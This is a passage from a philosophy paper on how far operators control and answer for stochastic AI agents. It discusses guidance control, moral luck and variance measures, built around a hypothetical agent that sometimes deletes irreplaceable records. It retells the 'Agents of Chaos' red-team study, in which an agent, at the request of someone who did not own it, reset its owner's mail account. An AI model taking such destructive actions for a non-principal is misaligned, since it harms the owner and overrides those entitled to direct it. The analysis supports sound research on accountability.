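So whether a sampler passes the test depends mostly on the words "for that reason", which are a detail in a theory of human deliberation. Fischer puts them in brackets and adds in a note that the person must act on the reason "qua reason", meaning because it is a reason.

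*Against Coercion* (2026) holds that weak responsiveness is enough for artificial agents, as it is for humans, and that current language models arguably show some already. Part of its evidence is that a model could not get through a demanding conversation without tracking what its user wants. This is the right sort of evidence because it concerns behaviour that changes when the reasons change, rather than just a model sometimes doing the right thing.

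We can make the requirement precise by comparing chances. Let $R$ be a reason and $a$ the action it favours. Run the agent many times with the reason present, and many times with the reason absent and everything else the same. The agent is responsive to $R$ if

$$P(a \mid R) - P(a \mid \text{not } R) \ge d \quad \text{and} \quad P(a \mid R) \ge t$$

for some thresholds *d* and *t*. The first condition means that the reason makes a real difference to what the agent does. The second means that the agent does the right thing reliably when the reason is present. Nozick's two requirements are the extreme case, where the probability of $a$ is 1 with the reason and 0 without it.

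In Mara's case, the reason is that the records have no other copy, and the action it favours is leaving them alone. We know that under instruction A the agent deletes them in 2% of runs. Here are two agents that both fit this figure, with further invented numbers for what they would do if a second copy existed and deleting the first were a sensible way to free some space:

| Agent under instruction A | Deletes the records when they are the only copy | Deletes them when another copy exists |
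|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2% | 60% |
| Indifferent | 2% | 2% |

The fact that the records are irreplaceable raises the attentive agent's chance of sparing them from 40% to 98%. It does not change the indifferent agent's chance. That agent usually spares the records, but not because they are irreplaceable. Both agents fail 2% of the time, so an operator who knew only the failure rate could not tell which one she had.

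The test has to keep everything else the same. If irreplaceable files also tend to be recent, an agent that spares recent files will seem to respond to the missing backup. To rule this out, a tester would have to add or remove the second copy without changing the dates. Because this version of the test concerns the particular reason at stake and not reasons in general, it also deals with Todd and Tognazzini's case of Tony, who could see that other people's pain mattered but not that yours did.

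Recognition itself also becomes partly random, unlike in the human theory, because an agent often reasons in generated text, which is sampled too. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which describes a scheme for building governance rules into an agent's reasoning, warns that the same query about a rule can produce different verdicts on compliance in different runs. Mara's agent might write in one run that it can find no other copy of the records, and in another run never look for one. The understandable pattern of recognition that moderate responsiveness requires may exist only in the frequencies over many runs, not in any single run.

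### Where the threshold comes from

Neither Fischer's theory nor Nozick's supplies values for *d* and *t*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can satisfy the tracking condition, and say that in practice we may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be. They think the threshold depends on where the system is used. A robot in healthcare, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

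This suggests that the threshold depends on the stakes. Instruction B lowers the chance of losing the records by 1.9 percentage points. If it takes Mara an extra five minutes to write, it is worth writing whenever the loss would be worse for the company than losing about 263 minutes of work (5 ÷ 0.019), or just under four and a half hours. Losing every customer record would presumably be far worse than that.

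But this calculation is about how careful Mara should have been, and it would be odd if it also determined how much control she had. A surgeon's hand is just as steady on a practice dummy as on a patient. It seems better to say that responsiveness comes in degrees, and that the stakes determine how much of it people should secure before they rely on an agent. The drawback is that we can't say whether she was in control until somebody makes a moral judgement about how much responsiveness was enough.

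If we judge the attentive agent responsive enough, then on the joint reading Mara and the agent form a responsive mechanism that failed to react to a good reason, as Matilda's did when she went on dancing. Surprisingly, Mara then has guidance control of the deletion, provided the mechanism is her own. The better the agent responds to reasons in general, the stronger the grounds on this reading for attributing its rare failures to her.

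That is the right result for a human lapse, since a generally sensible person has less of an excuse than someone who could never see reason. But in Mara's case, nobody gave in to temptation. The lapse was the agent's. It would be hers only if she had made the agent's choices her own in something like the way Fischer and Ravizza require, and typing a sentence into a box does not obviously do that.

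### When the outcome only probably would not have occurred

The outer-process reading avoids this difficulty but has another. Mara passes the inner stage if her deliberation could have led her to type instruction B, for instance if a colleague had reminded her about the records. At the outer stage, Fischer requires that the deletion "would not occur" if she had typed B, the same type of process had occurred and no new triggering event had intervened. But under B the deletion would still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring.

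Taken strictly, the wording implies that people control almost nothing. A driver who fails to brake and hits a cyclist might have skidded into the cyclist even if they had braked, but we would still say the driver had control because that possibility is small.

Mara's one alternative that satisfies the strict wording is to leave the agent off and clear the disk by hand. Whether it counts depends on what type of process we hold fixed. In Assassin, Fischer and Ravizza describe the process as just ordinary physical laws with no abnormal circumstances. If Mara's process is that broad, leaving the agent off counts, and she has guidance control of the deletion. But then anyone who starts an agent has guidance control of whatever it does, and their only possible excuse is that they could not have known what it would do. If the process has to be a run of this agent, we can only compare instructions,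 and the clause needs repair.

The simplest repair is to require only that the alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Under B, the chance of deletion falls from 2% to 0.1%, a 95% reduction. Mara passes if that reduction is large enough.

We could instead keep the strict wording and hold the sampling noise fixed. In the simplified version of the case, a single random number determined the outcome of the run. Whether that number would also have led to the deletion under B is a definite fact, so "would not occur" has a definite answer. However, we can apply the same random numbers to a different instruction in more than one way, and the answer can depend on which way we use.

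A third possibility applies Fischer's rule about triggering events. When we imagine Sam lowering his gun, we assume that Jack does not fire his rifle, because he did not actually fire it. Similarly, Mara never gave instruction B, so no unlucky draw under B actually happened. If we also assume no such draw when we imagine her giving B, the records are certain to survive.

This last repair counts far too many cases as control. Suppose the only alternative had been instruction A with "please" added, which leaves the risk at 2%. No unlucky draw actually happened under that version either, so the repair would require us to assume that none would have. Mara would then count as controlling the deletion because she could have added "please". Any other alternative would also give her control, however dangerous it was, as long as it needed bad luck to cause harm. It also seems wrong to treat the draw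 like Jack's shot, because his shot would start a new causal chain from outside, whereas the draw is a step in the process that Mara's own instruction sets off.

| Repair | Alternative: instruction B | Alternative: instruction A with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance | Passes (2% falls to 0.1%) | Fails (still 2%) |
| Same noise | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw |
| Draw as a triggering event | Passes | Passes |

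Holding the noise fixed has a milder form of the same problem. Adding "please" to Mara's request would change the model's scores at every later step, so the same random numbers might well have produced a different command. It could therefore be true that the records would have survived if she had said "please". But she had no way of knowing that, and saying "please" does not generally protect records. This may help explain why these records were lost, but it does not show that Mara's wording steered the agent.

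The lower-chance repair fits the theory best. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Fischer and Ravizza consider alternative scenarios only to find out whether the actual mechanism has "some actually operative dispositional feature". A chance of deletion that depends on the instruction is such a feature, and the process has it however the draw turns out. The repair also keeps the earlier results. Joan cannot lower the chance that the missile hits Washington, so she does not control whether the city is bombed. Sam could have lowered the mayor's chance of dying almost to nothing, if we still assume that Jack does not shoot.

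We still have to decide how to measure the reduction. The proportion of the risk that was avoidable seems a better guide than the number of percentage points. Mara could have lowered the risk by only 1.9 points, but a reduction that small can matter. If someone points a revolver with fifty chambers and one bullet at a colleague and pulls the trigger, the risk is also 2%, and we would not excuse the shooter because it could not have fallen by more than two points. Proportion alone, though, would treat a fall from two in a billion to one in a billion as a substantial gain, so we need both figures and must again consider the stakes.

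### Whose reasons, and which

Only Mara gives her agent instructions, so it is fairly clear whose reasons the agent should follow. This was not clear at all in the first case in *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. Natalie, who had no authority over Chris's agent, Ash, asked it to keep a secret and emailed it a made-up password. Ash agreed, but then mentioned in a shared chat channel that there was a secret, and Natalie told it to delete the email.

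Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. It said it could reset the whole account, which would delete every email, stop syncing that message, or try again through a web browser. It also said Natalie could delete the message from her own sent folder, which it called the cleanest solution. Natalie asked for the reset. Ash kept looking for other tools and offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. After she approved it, Ash asked her to confirm. She did, and Ash reset the account.

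Ash lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The phrase "deleted the mail server" overstates the damage, because the reset erased only the local setup. The email with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, so the reset had not protected the secret.

On the outer-process reading, Natalie had guidance control of the reset. She could have responded to a reason to stop, and since Ash waited for her approval more than once, the reset would very probably not have happened without it. Chris may have had guidance control too, since limiting who could direct the agent would have made the reset much less likely. *Agents of Chaos* lists the person who asked, the agent, the owner, the developers of the surrounding software and the model's provider as candidates for fault, without choosing among them. Guidance control does not single anyone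 out either, because several people can have it over the same event, but it does make Natalie a clearer candidate than the list suggests.

On the joint reading, Ash tracked Natalie's reasons quite closely, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracking, but failed to track those of Chris, who wanted working email. Their definition requires only that the relevant reasons belong to humans, who can be designers or legislators as well as operators, and the reasons can be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, they count the weapon as under meaningful human control. Whether Ash met the tracking condition therefore depends on whose reasons are relevant, which they say is a moral question on which people can disagree.

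*Agents of Chaos* partly attributes the failure to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves and whom its actions affect. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, and Kozlovski (2025) examines this proposal in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A driver's wish to steer right is a proximal reason, and the plan to get home safely is a more distal one. Under their rule, a system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over, because her wish to drive has come into conflict with safety.

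The rule works well for Mara. Freeing space is a proximal reason and keeping the business running is a distal one, so an agent that followed the rule would not sacrifice the records to free space. The rule is less helpful with Ash, because both people had distal reasons. Natalie wanted to protect a secret and Chris wanted to use email. We think Chris's reason should take priority because the account belonged to Chris, but ownership has nothing to do with how proximal a reason is.

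Herman Veluwenkamp, whose proposal Kozlovski also discusses, distinguishes motivating reasons, for which people in fact act, from normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action. He thinks systems should track the normative ones. This fits the theory of guidance control, since addicts act on motivating reasons all the time but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. It also gives the right answer about Ash. Natalie wanted the reset, but there was hardly any good reason for it, because she could have deleted her own copy of the message or, had the password been real, changed it.

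Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. An agent that overrules its operator whenever the balance of reasons is against them might do a great deal of good, but we would not normally say that the operator controls it. The term "meaningful human control" covers both tracking good reasons and obeying a particular person, although these are different things.

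One response is to settle in advance which reasons count. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend giving a system an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out what the system ought and ought not to do as well as what it can do. Ash's domain might have included a rule that only the owner can approve irreversible changes to the owner's accounts. The car's domain could rule out driving over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge but let the passenger choose the destination.

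However we choose the relevant reasons, a single run tells us little about how well an agent tracks them. Ash had identified a better solution before it ran the reset, and might have insisted on it in another run. *Agents of Chaos* set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. In another case, Natalie asked two agents built on the same model to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. The agents had separate histories, so sampling may not explain the difference, but we can't safely treat either response as typical of the model.

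### When reasons leave the choice open

Often the reasons do not favour one action, although we have assumed so far that they do. Kozlovski distinguishes between two such situations. In the first, the options are equally good, and it is rational to pick one at random. In the second, neither option is better, but they are not equally good either, as in the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is widespread.

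Sampling does no harm when the options are equally good. If Mara's agent can free enough space by clearing either of two caches, it doesn't matter if it picks a different one each day. How badly an agent responds to reasons is therefore better measured by how often it leaves the set of acceptable actions than by how much its runs vary. Mara's agent leaves that set in 2% of runs under A, even if no two of the other 98% are alike. Many of the early divergences that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between coding runs could have been between equally good ways to start.

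We can adjust the probabilistic test by replacing the single right action $a$ with the set of actions that the reasons permit. The test then requires the agent to stay within that set often enough, and to shift to the new set when the reasons change.

Cases of true underdetermination, where the reasons do not settle the choice, are harder. Suppose the agent can free the space by deleting either the marketing team's old videos or the engineers' old test results. Both teams have some claim to keep their files, but neither claim is clearly stronger, and no common unit exists for comparing them. The agent samples and deletes the videos. That choice is within the acceptable set, so the agent passes the test. But if the marketing team asks why it lost its files and the engineers did not, there may be no explanation except that the agent chose at random.

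Kozlovski makes a similar point about a doctor who acts on an AI system's recommendation to give an organ to one patient when another had an equally reasonable claim. Pointing to the first patient's age does not justify the choice if other factors favoured the second. This is a problem of answerability, the requirement that someone can properly be asked to justify what happened. Ruth Chang, a philosopher Kozlovski discusses, thinks that in such cases people can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it, but a sampler's draw does not commit anyone to the option it selects.

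Random choice may sometimes be acceptable here. People sometimes use lotteries to divide things fairly when claims are close, and the losers may accept the result. But in a lottery, somebody has decided to leave the matter to chance and can defend that decision. When an agent settles on the videos by sampling, probably nobody has decided this, and nobody may even notice that there was a choice. Kozlovski mentions a proposal that AI systems make no recommendation in such cases. An agent could similarly stop and ask Mara which files to delete, but if these choices are as common as Kozlovski thinks, it would have to ask so often that delegating the task might save her little work.

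## Whether chance takes control away

If lowering the chance of an outcome is enough for control, Mara can control the deletion even though a random draw decided whether it happened. Many philosophers would find this odd, because luck and control seem to exclude each other. They have mostly made this objection to libertarians about free will, who believe that we have it and that determinism would rule it out. Libertarians usually conclude that some free choices are undetermined, meaning that nothing before the choice settles what the person will choose. Their critics object that such a choice is just luck.

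### Replaying Alice's choice

The best-known version is Peter van Inwagen's rollback argument of 2000, which *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism* (Babakhanian, 2024) quotes at length. In it, Alice must either lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. God then resets the universe to exactly how it was a minute before she spoke, lets events run again, and does this a thousand times.

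Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, divides the argument into premises. With one step added from Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*, it runs:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then as the replays mount up, the proportion in which she lies will almost certainly settle at some figure.
2. If the proportion settles, each replay has a definite probability of a lie, equal to that figure.
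3. The original choice began from the same state as the replays, so it had the same probability.
4. If an act has a definite probability beforehand, it is a matter of chance whether the person does it, and so the act is not free.
5. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free.

Step 3 rules out the replays as the source of the randomness, since nothing God does later can affect the original choice. Step 4 relies on intuition. Van Inwagen supposes that Alice has told the truth in about half of 726 replays, and asks what we would think as the 727th begins. She has the same character, beliefs and reasons every time. If our welfare depended on her honesty, we could only consider ourselves lucky when she told the truth.

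Agent causation, the view that Alice herself, rather than any event in her mind, causes the choice, doesn't seem to help. She would then cause a choice to tell the truth in about half the replays and a choice to lie in the others, and which choice she caused would still look like chance.

Van Inwagen is sure that free will exists, but he thinks there are strong arguments both that it is incompatible with determinism and that it is incompatible with indeterminism. One of the arguments must therefore contain a mistake, and because he can't find it, he says that free will "remains a mystery".

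### Whether the choice has a probability

Buchak rejects step 1. We expect the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses to settle because we assume that the coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, which the proportion will approach by the law of large numbers. To expect the same of Alice, we have to assume that her lying has a probability, which is what van Inwagen set out to prove. Nothing in the story rules out a pattern in which she lies once, tells the truth 9 times, lies 90 times, tells the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever.

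Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, grants this but argues that libertarians still need probabilities. If Alice can act rationally, then stronger reasons for honesty should generally make her more likely to tell the truth. Her choice therefore has a probability, even if it is as vague as "about 0.8", and the vagueness does not make the choice look any less like chance. This seems right, because Alice's reasons are the same in every replay, and it is hard to see how they could guide her if she followed Buchak's pattern.

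In *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, Hartman considers a reply that denies that Alice's choice would vary between replays. Followers of the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina hold that there is a fixed fact about what each person would freely do in each complete set of circumstances. If the fact is that Alice would tell the truth, she tells it in all thousand replays, and her choice does not seem to be a matter of chance.

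But Hartman concludes that this reply fails. Each such fact concerns one exact history of the universe. If we change something remote and irrelevant, such as a swerve of dust before the Big Bang, a separate fact applies, and it may be that Alice would lie. We can imagine a bank of monitors that show her in many histories with only trivial differences like this. She would probably tell the truth on some screens and lie on others, and the impression of chance would return. (Similarly, the result of rerunning an AI agent with a fixed seed is still luck for an operator who could not foresee it.)

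### Whether a probability removes control

*Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism* (Cogley, 2015) discusses work in which Christopher Franklin rejects step 4. Roughly, Franklin thinks Alice is able to do something if she does it in enough possible situations where the laws of nature are the same and she is much as she actually is. She lies in many of the replays and tells the truth in many others, so she is able to do either. For Franklin, the thought experiment only describes libertarianism "in a rather colorful way". Schlosser objects in another paper that this leaves Alice with two abilities but no power to select which one she exercises.

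Cogley tries to meet the objection by asking how well the frequencies fit the person. Three people on their way to important meetings each see an assault and stop to help. When God replays their choices, this is what happens:

| Person | Attitude | Replays in which they help |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | Truly torn between helping and the meeting | About half |
| Jan | Firmly believes she should help and has resolved to | About half |
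| Stan | Same as Jan | 978 out of 1,000 |

Jan would be horrified to learn her record, whereas Anne would not be surprised by hers. Cogley concludes that Jan has less control than Anne or Stan because her choices fit her commitments so badly. As Cogley notes, the account resembles Fischer and Ravizza's, except that it is based on repeats of the same situation rather than on different situations. The account is awkward for libertarians, because the choices of people wholly committed to helping would fit their commitments perfectly only if they helped every time, as they would if their commitments determined their choices. Cogley says that libertarians must deny that this is full control, and simply assumes that having a real alternative adds something.

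Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, defends van Inwagen's worry without relying on the words "chance" and "luck", because a critic had accused van Inwagen of switching between their meanings. In Shabo's example, Clara turns the key of a machine that uses quantum events to light either a red or a white bulb. It may be up to her whether a bulb lights, but it isn't up to anyone which one does. Scientists have also secretly put a device in her head. Half the time, the device scrambles her deliberation and makes it random whether she turns the key. The rest of the time, it does nothing, and she makes an ordinary undetermined choice.

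Shabo argues that Clara's scrambled choice is no more up to her than the colour of the light, and that her ordinary choice is no more up to her than the scrambled one. The obvious reply is that only the ordinary choice is based on her reasons. But she has reasons both for turning the key and for leaving it alone, and Shabo says that acting on one set does not make it up to her which set prevailed. He claims only that libertarians still need to explain how the two choices differ, not that he has proved free will and indeterminism incompatible.

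It is fair to demand this of libertarians, who think responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Fischer doesn't have to meet the demand, because guidance control doesn't require that ability.

### Rerunning an AI agent

A tester can replay an AI agent by restoring the server from a saved copy, giving instruction A again and letting the sampler draw new random numbers. Bjarnason and colleagues did much the same when they ran coding agents ten times on each task. Buchak's reply does not help here because the sampler draws from definite probabilities, so the proportion of runs that delete the records will settle at a fixed value, which is 2% in Mara's case.

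But the agent's reruns begin after Mara has sent her instruction, whereas Alice's begin before she chooses and so raise a doubt about the choice itself. Mara's instruction is the same in every rerun, so the reruns can't be used to judge whether she chose it freely. The agent would delete the records in 2% of runs whether her past had determined her to choose A or she had been as torn as Anne. The chance comes between her choice and its result, so it could take away only her control over the result.

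Mara's position is more like Clara's at the machine. Nobody controls which bulb lights once Clara has turned the key, and Mara can't control the draw once she has sent instruction A, unless she watches the run and stops it. However, Shabo expressly sets aside any influence Clara may have had over the odds. Mara's influence over the odds is the important part of her case, because choosing B would have made the deletion twenty times less likely.

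### Controlling a rate and controlling a run

Mara sets the rate at which the agent deletes the records, but she doesn't determine in which runs it deletes them. How much this matters depends on the number of runs. An operator who gave instruction A once a week for a year, with the disk in the same state each time, would have about a 65% chance of losing the records at some point. With instruction B, the chance would be about 5%.

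Chance matters much less over many runs. Suppose a hosting company gives instruction A on 1,000 servers like Mara's, each with its own customer records, and the runs are independent. It will lose about 20 sets of records, and nearly always between 10 and 30. With instruction B it would lose about one. The company can't blame its 20 losses on bad luck, since it chose a policy that was almost certain to produce roughly that many. But chance may be the only explanation for why one particular customer's records were lost and not another's.

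This also helps with the disagreement between Cogley and Shabo. Cogley's frequencies show how well people govern what they do in general. Stan fails to help the victim in 22 of 1,000 replays (2.2%), which is close to the agent's failure rate under A, and he seems mostly in command of himself. But his good record in the other 978 replays doesn't show that he was in command in any one of the 22 where he walks past. Shabo's worry is about the single occasion, so good frequencies don't remove it.

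But an operator's lack of control over the draw is a poor excuse if she controlled the odds. Someone who fires the fifty-chamber revolver at a colleague does not control which chamber comes up either. Mara had a near-complete power to avoid the deletion, but no comparable power to cause it with instruction A. If she had secretly wanted the records gone and typed A hoping to lose them, her method would have been very unreliable and its success a fluke, but we would still blame her for the deletion.

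So "guidance" is a slightly misleading word for Mara's control over the deletion. A driver who turns the wheel right makes the car go right, but under instruction A the records stayed safe 98 times in 100. It is more accurate to say that she controlled the risk of deletion, and that any responsibility she has for the deletion comes from her control of that risk.

### Two operators, one bad draw

Suppose Leo looks after an identical server at another company. He gives instruction A to the same agent, for the same reasons as Mara and with the same amount of thought. His run frees some space and does no harm, whereas Mara loses her company's customer records.

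Philosophers call it moral luck when we are right to judge people for something that depends significantly on factors outside their control. Luck in how an action turns out is known as resultant luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces the problem to the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we shouldn't judge two people differently if the only other differences between them are outside their control. Only the draw separates Mara from Leo, so they are equally to blame. (They might both be blameless, depending on what they should have known about the risk.)

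Michael Zimmerman accepts this conclusion but distinguishes how responsible people are (the degree of their responsibility) from what they are responsible for (its scope). *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* (Rolffs, 2023) quotes his claim that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". On this view, Mara is responsible for more than Leo is, because she is responsible for the loss of the records, but she is no more blameworthy.

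David Enoch supports the same conclusion by comparing moral judgment with judgments of rationality. A basketball coach has to decide who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether the coach chose sensibly, given the odds, without knowing whether the ball went in. Presumably, we can judge the morality of a decision in the same way.

The main difficulty is deciding how much luck to discount. Luck affects circumstances and character as well as results, and Thomas Nagel thought that if we discount all of it, nothing remains for us to judge. Suppose Priya would also have typed instruction A if her disk had filled up, but it never did. Her circumstances were lucky, just as Leo's draw was. Zimmerman would discount this luck too, and say that Priya is as blameworthy as Mara although there is nothing she is responsible *for*. Many people will find that hard to accept. His view also depends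 on there being a fact about what Priya would freely have done, and critics doubt that there always is one.

Someone could resist this extension by holding that people are to blame for the risks they actually take, whatever the results. That would distinguish Leo, who exposed his company's records to a 2% risk, from Priya, who exposed nobody to any risk. But this limits the Control Principle to luck in results, and that limit needs a justification beyond giving a more comfortable answer.

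Michael Moore thinks results affect blame. We resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Moore argues that the best explanation of these reactions is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He adds that in everyday speech "luck" means something freakish, and "control" does not require power over every condition of success. A murderer whose bullet hits its target controlled the killing in this ordinary sense, even though a gale could have blown the bullet off course.

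This last point counts less against Mara than against the murderer. A well-aimed shot normally kills, but the deletion is an unusual result of instruction A. If luck means a departure from what normally happens, Mara was unlucky in Moore's sense too.

Moore's critics say we react this way because we treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery fit this explanation. Participants who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both people equally. Those who saw only one case blamed the person more when the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they also judged that person to be more negligent.

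The inference is often reasonable. Suppose we know that an operator gave either instruction A or instruction B, and we think the two equally likely. If the agent deletes the records, the probability that the operator gave the careless instruction rises to about 95%:

$$P(A \mid \text{deletion}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.001} \approx 0.95$$

If the run is harmless, the probability falls only slightly, to 49.5%. So it makes sense to be suspicious of operators whose agents cause damage. But once we know that Mara and Leo both wrote A, we learn nothing more from the deletion about how careful either of them was.

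These findings about how people judge weaken Moore's argument, which rests on our reactions and on a claim about what best explains them, though they do not settle how people should judge. The better view seems to be that Mara and Leo are equally to blame, at least for the choice they both made.

The loss itself surely still matters somehow to Mara's position. Andrew Khoury objects that responsibility for results is empty on Zimmerman's view, because it makes no difference to how blameworthy anyone is. Khoury would drop it and hold people responsible only for what they inwardly will. Rolffs replies that a murderer would then not be responsible for the victim's death, and perhaps not even for moving a finger. He instead proposes two kinds of responsibility. Internal responsibility is for what people will, and luck in results does not affect it. External responsibility is for their actions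 and the consequences, and luck can affect both its scope and its degree. Mara and Leo would be equal in internal responsibility, but only Mara would have any external responsibility for lost records.

Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret suggests what this might involve. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander would not, and may want to make amends. Susan Wolf thinks there is a virtue in taking responsibility for the consequences of what we do, even beyond what justice requires. Mara should probably help to rebuild the records and apologise to the customers, and it would be strange if she felt no worse than Leo. Leo has nobody to apologise to, but he has as much reason as she does to write a more careful instruction next time.

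## Control as a share of the variation in outcomes

Mara controlled the risk to the records but not the draw, so we might ask how much of what happened was due to her. Variance-based tests try to measure this, but they rest on two different ideas. One is that an agent is under control if its runs hardly differ from each other. The other is that the operator has control to the extent that the differences between runs come from her, however large those differences are.

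### Agents that always do the same thing

Engineers have good reasons to want an agent's outcomes to vary little between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that American aviation regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. They score an agent's consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the proportion of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if all succeed or all fail.

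But an agent can also be consistent because it always fails. If an agent deleted Mara's records on every run, whatever she wrote, its outcomes would not vary and it would get a perfect score for consistency, yet it is hard to think of an agent less under her control. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim that consistency amounts to control. They warn that a consistent agent can pursue goals its user never intended, and they score broken rules and the severity of harm separately.

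It therefore helps to split an agent's errors into a systematic part and a part that changes from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this with a standard formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the agent's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its runs scatter around that average. They call the variance part, as a proportion of the total error, "error-incoherence". If we count a deletion as 1 and the right outcome as 0, an agent that deletes with probability $p$ has a mean squared error of $p$, of which $p^2$ is bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance. Here is how Mara's agent compares with the one that always deletes:

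| Agent | Runs that delete the records | Consistency score | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 100% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Mara's, instruction A | 2% | 0.922 | 98% |
| Mara's, instruction B | 0.1% | 0.996 | 99.9% |

If low scatter counts as control, the worst agent ranks best in both of the last two columns. The careful instruction also increases the share of error due to variance, because it removes most of the errors and the few that remain happen by chance.

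This quirk matters for one of the main findings in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence often rose with model size on hard questions. They suggested that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reply that the ratio can rise simply because a model gets more questions right. Using the original code, they found that a made-up model that gives the correct answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. They then looked at three families of open models on the hardest fifth of a general knowledge test. In every family, the largest model changed its answers less than the smallest did.

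That seems a fair criticism of the finding about size, but it does less to weaken the finding that errors become more random the longer a model reasons or acts. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, accuracy was about the same, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent. Agents take many steps, so this finding is more relevant to Mara.

Removing the randomness may not give her more control, because an agent that follows a fixed procedure can repeat a bad plan every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried removing it from three small models that operate a computer's desktop, by setting the temperature to zero and using routines that prevent the batch effects described earlier. The proportion of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and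 from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

Clearer instructions worked better. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what would count as success, the same measure rose for all three of the stronger models they tried, for example from 45.4% to 57.6% for an agent built on GPT-5. They had the scoring scripts in front of them as they wrote, an advantage operators don't have. Still, Mara does the same kind of thing when she writes B, and it can work without removing any of the randomness.

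A small spread in outcomes makes it easier to learn what an agent does. Mara could discover the agent that always deletes by trying it once on a copy of the server, but the agent that deletes in 2% of runs would get through 50 such trials without a deletion about 36% of the time. Knowing what an agent does helps a person control it, but control also requires that someone be able to change what it does.

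### How much of the variation is Mara's?

The other idea looks more promising, because it at least mentions the operator. Let $D$ be 1 if a run deletes the records and 0 if it doesn't, and let $I$ be the instruction. The law of total variance splits the variance of $D$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(E[D \mid I]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid I)]$$

The first term is the variance between the two instructions' average results, which we can credit to whoever chooses the instruction. The second is the variance among runs with the same instruction, which here comes from the random draw.

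To calculate the share, we have to say how often each instruction occurs. Suppose Mara uses A and B equally often over many runs. The average risk is then 1.05%, and the total variance is $0.0105 \times 0.9895 \approx 0.01039$. Each instruction's risk differs from the average by 0.95 percentage points, so her choice contributes $0.0095^2 \approx 0.00009$ to the variance. That is about 0.9% of the total, so by this measure the draw accounts for more than 99% of the control.

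We can do the same with entropy, which measures uncertainty about a result:

$$H(D) = -\sum_d p(d)\log_2 p(d)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Before we know which instruction Mara used, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.084 bits. Once we know, it is 0.141 bits for A or 0.011 for B, an average of 0.076. So her choice accounts for about 9% of the entropy, ten times its share of the variance.

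We can't tell from either number that choosing A makes the loss twenty times more likely. Deletions are rare under both instructions, so knowing that Mara wrote A barely helps us predict whether this run will delete the records. However often she uses each instruction, her share of the variance never exceeds about 1.2%.

### The ResQu measure

The best developed measure of this type comes from engineering. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to calculate the human's causal responsibility when a person and a machine produce an outcome together. (The journal version appeared in 2020.) They define it as

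$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the action that the whole system carries out and $Y$ stands for all the automation's variables: what it senses, what it infers and which action it selects. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains when we know everything about the automation. If knowing the automation tells us nothing about $Z$, the human's score is 1. If it tells us everything, the score is 0.

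Their main example is a weapon that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. The operator also has some independent information and makes the final decision to fire or hold back. The operator and the machine each have a sensitivity, which is the distance between the average readings they get from targets and from other objects, measured in standard deviations. Assuming that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and shares its designers' view of the costs of each mistake, Douer and Meyer get these results:

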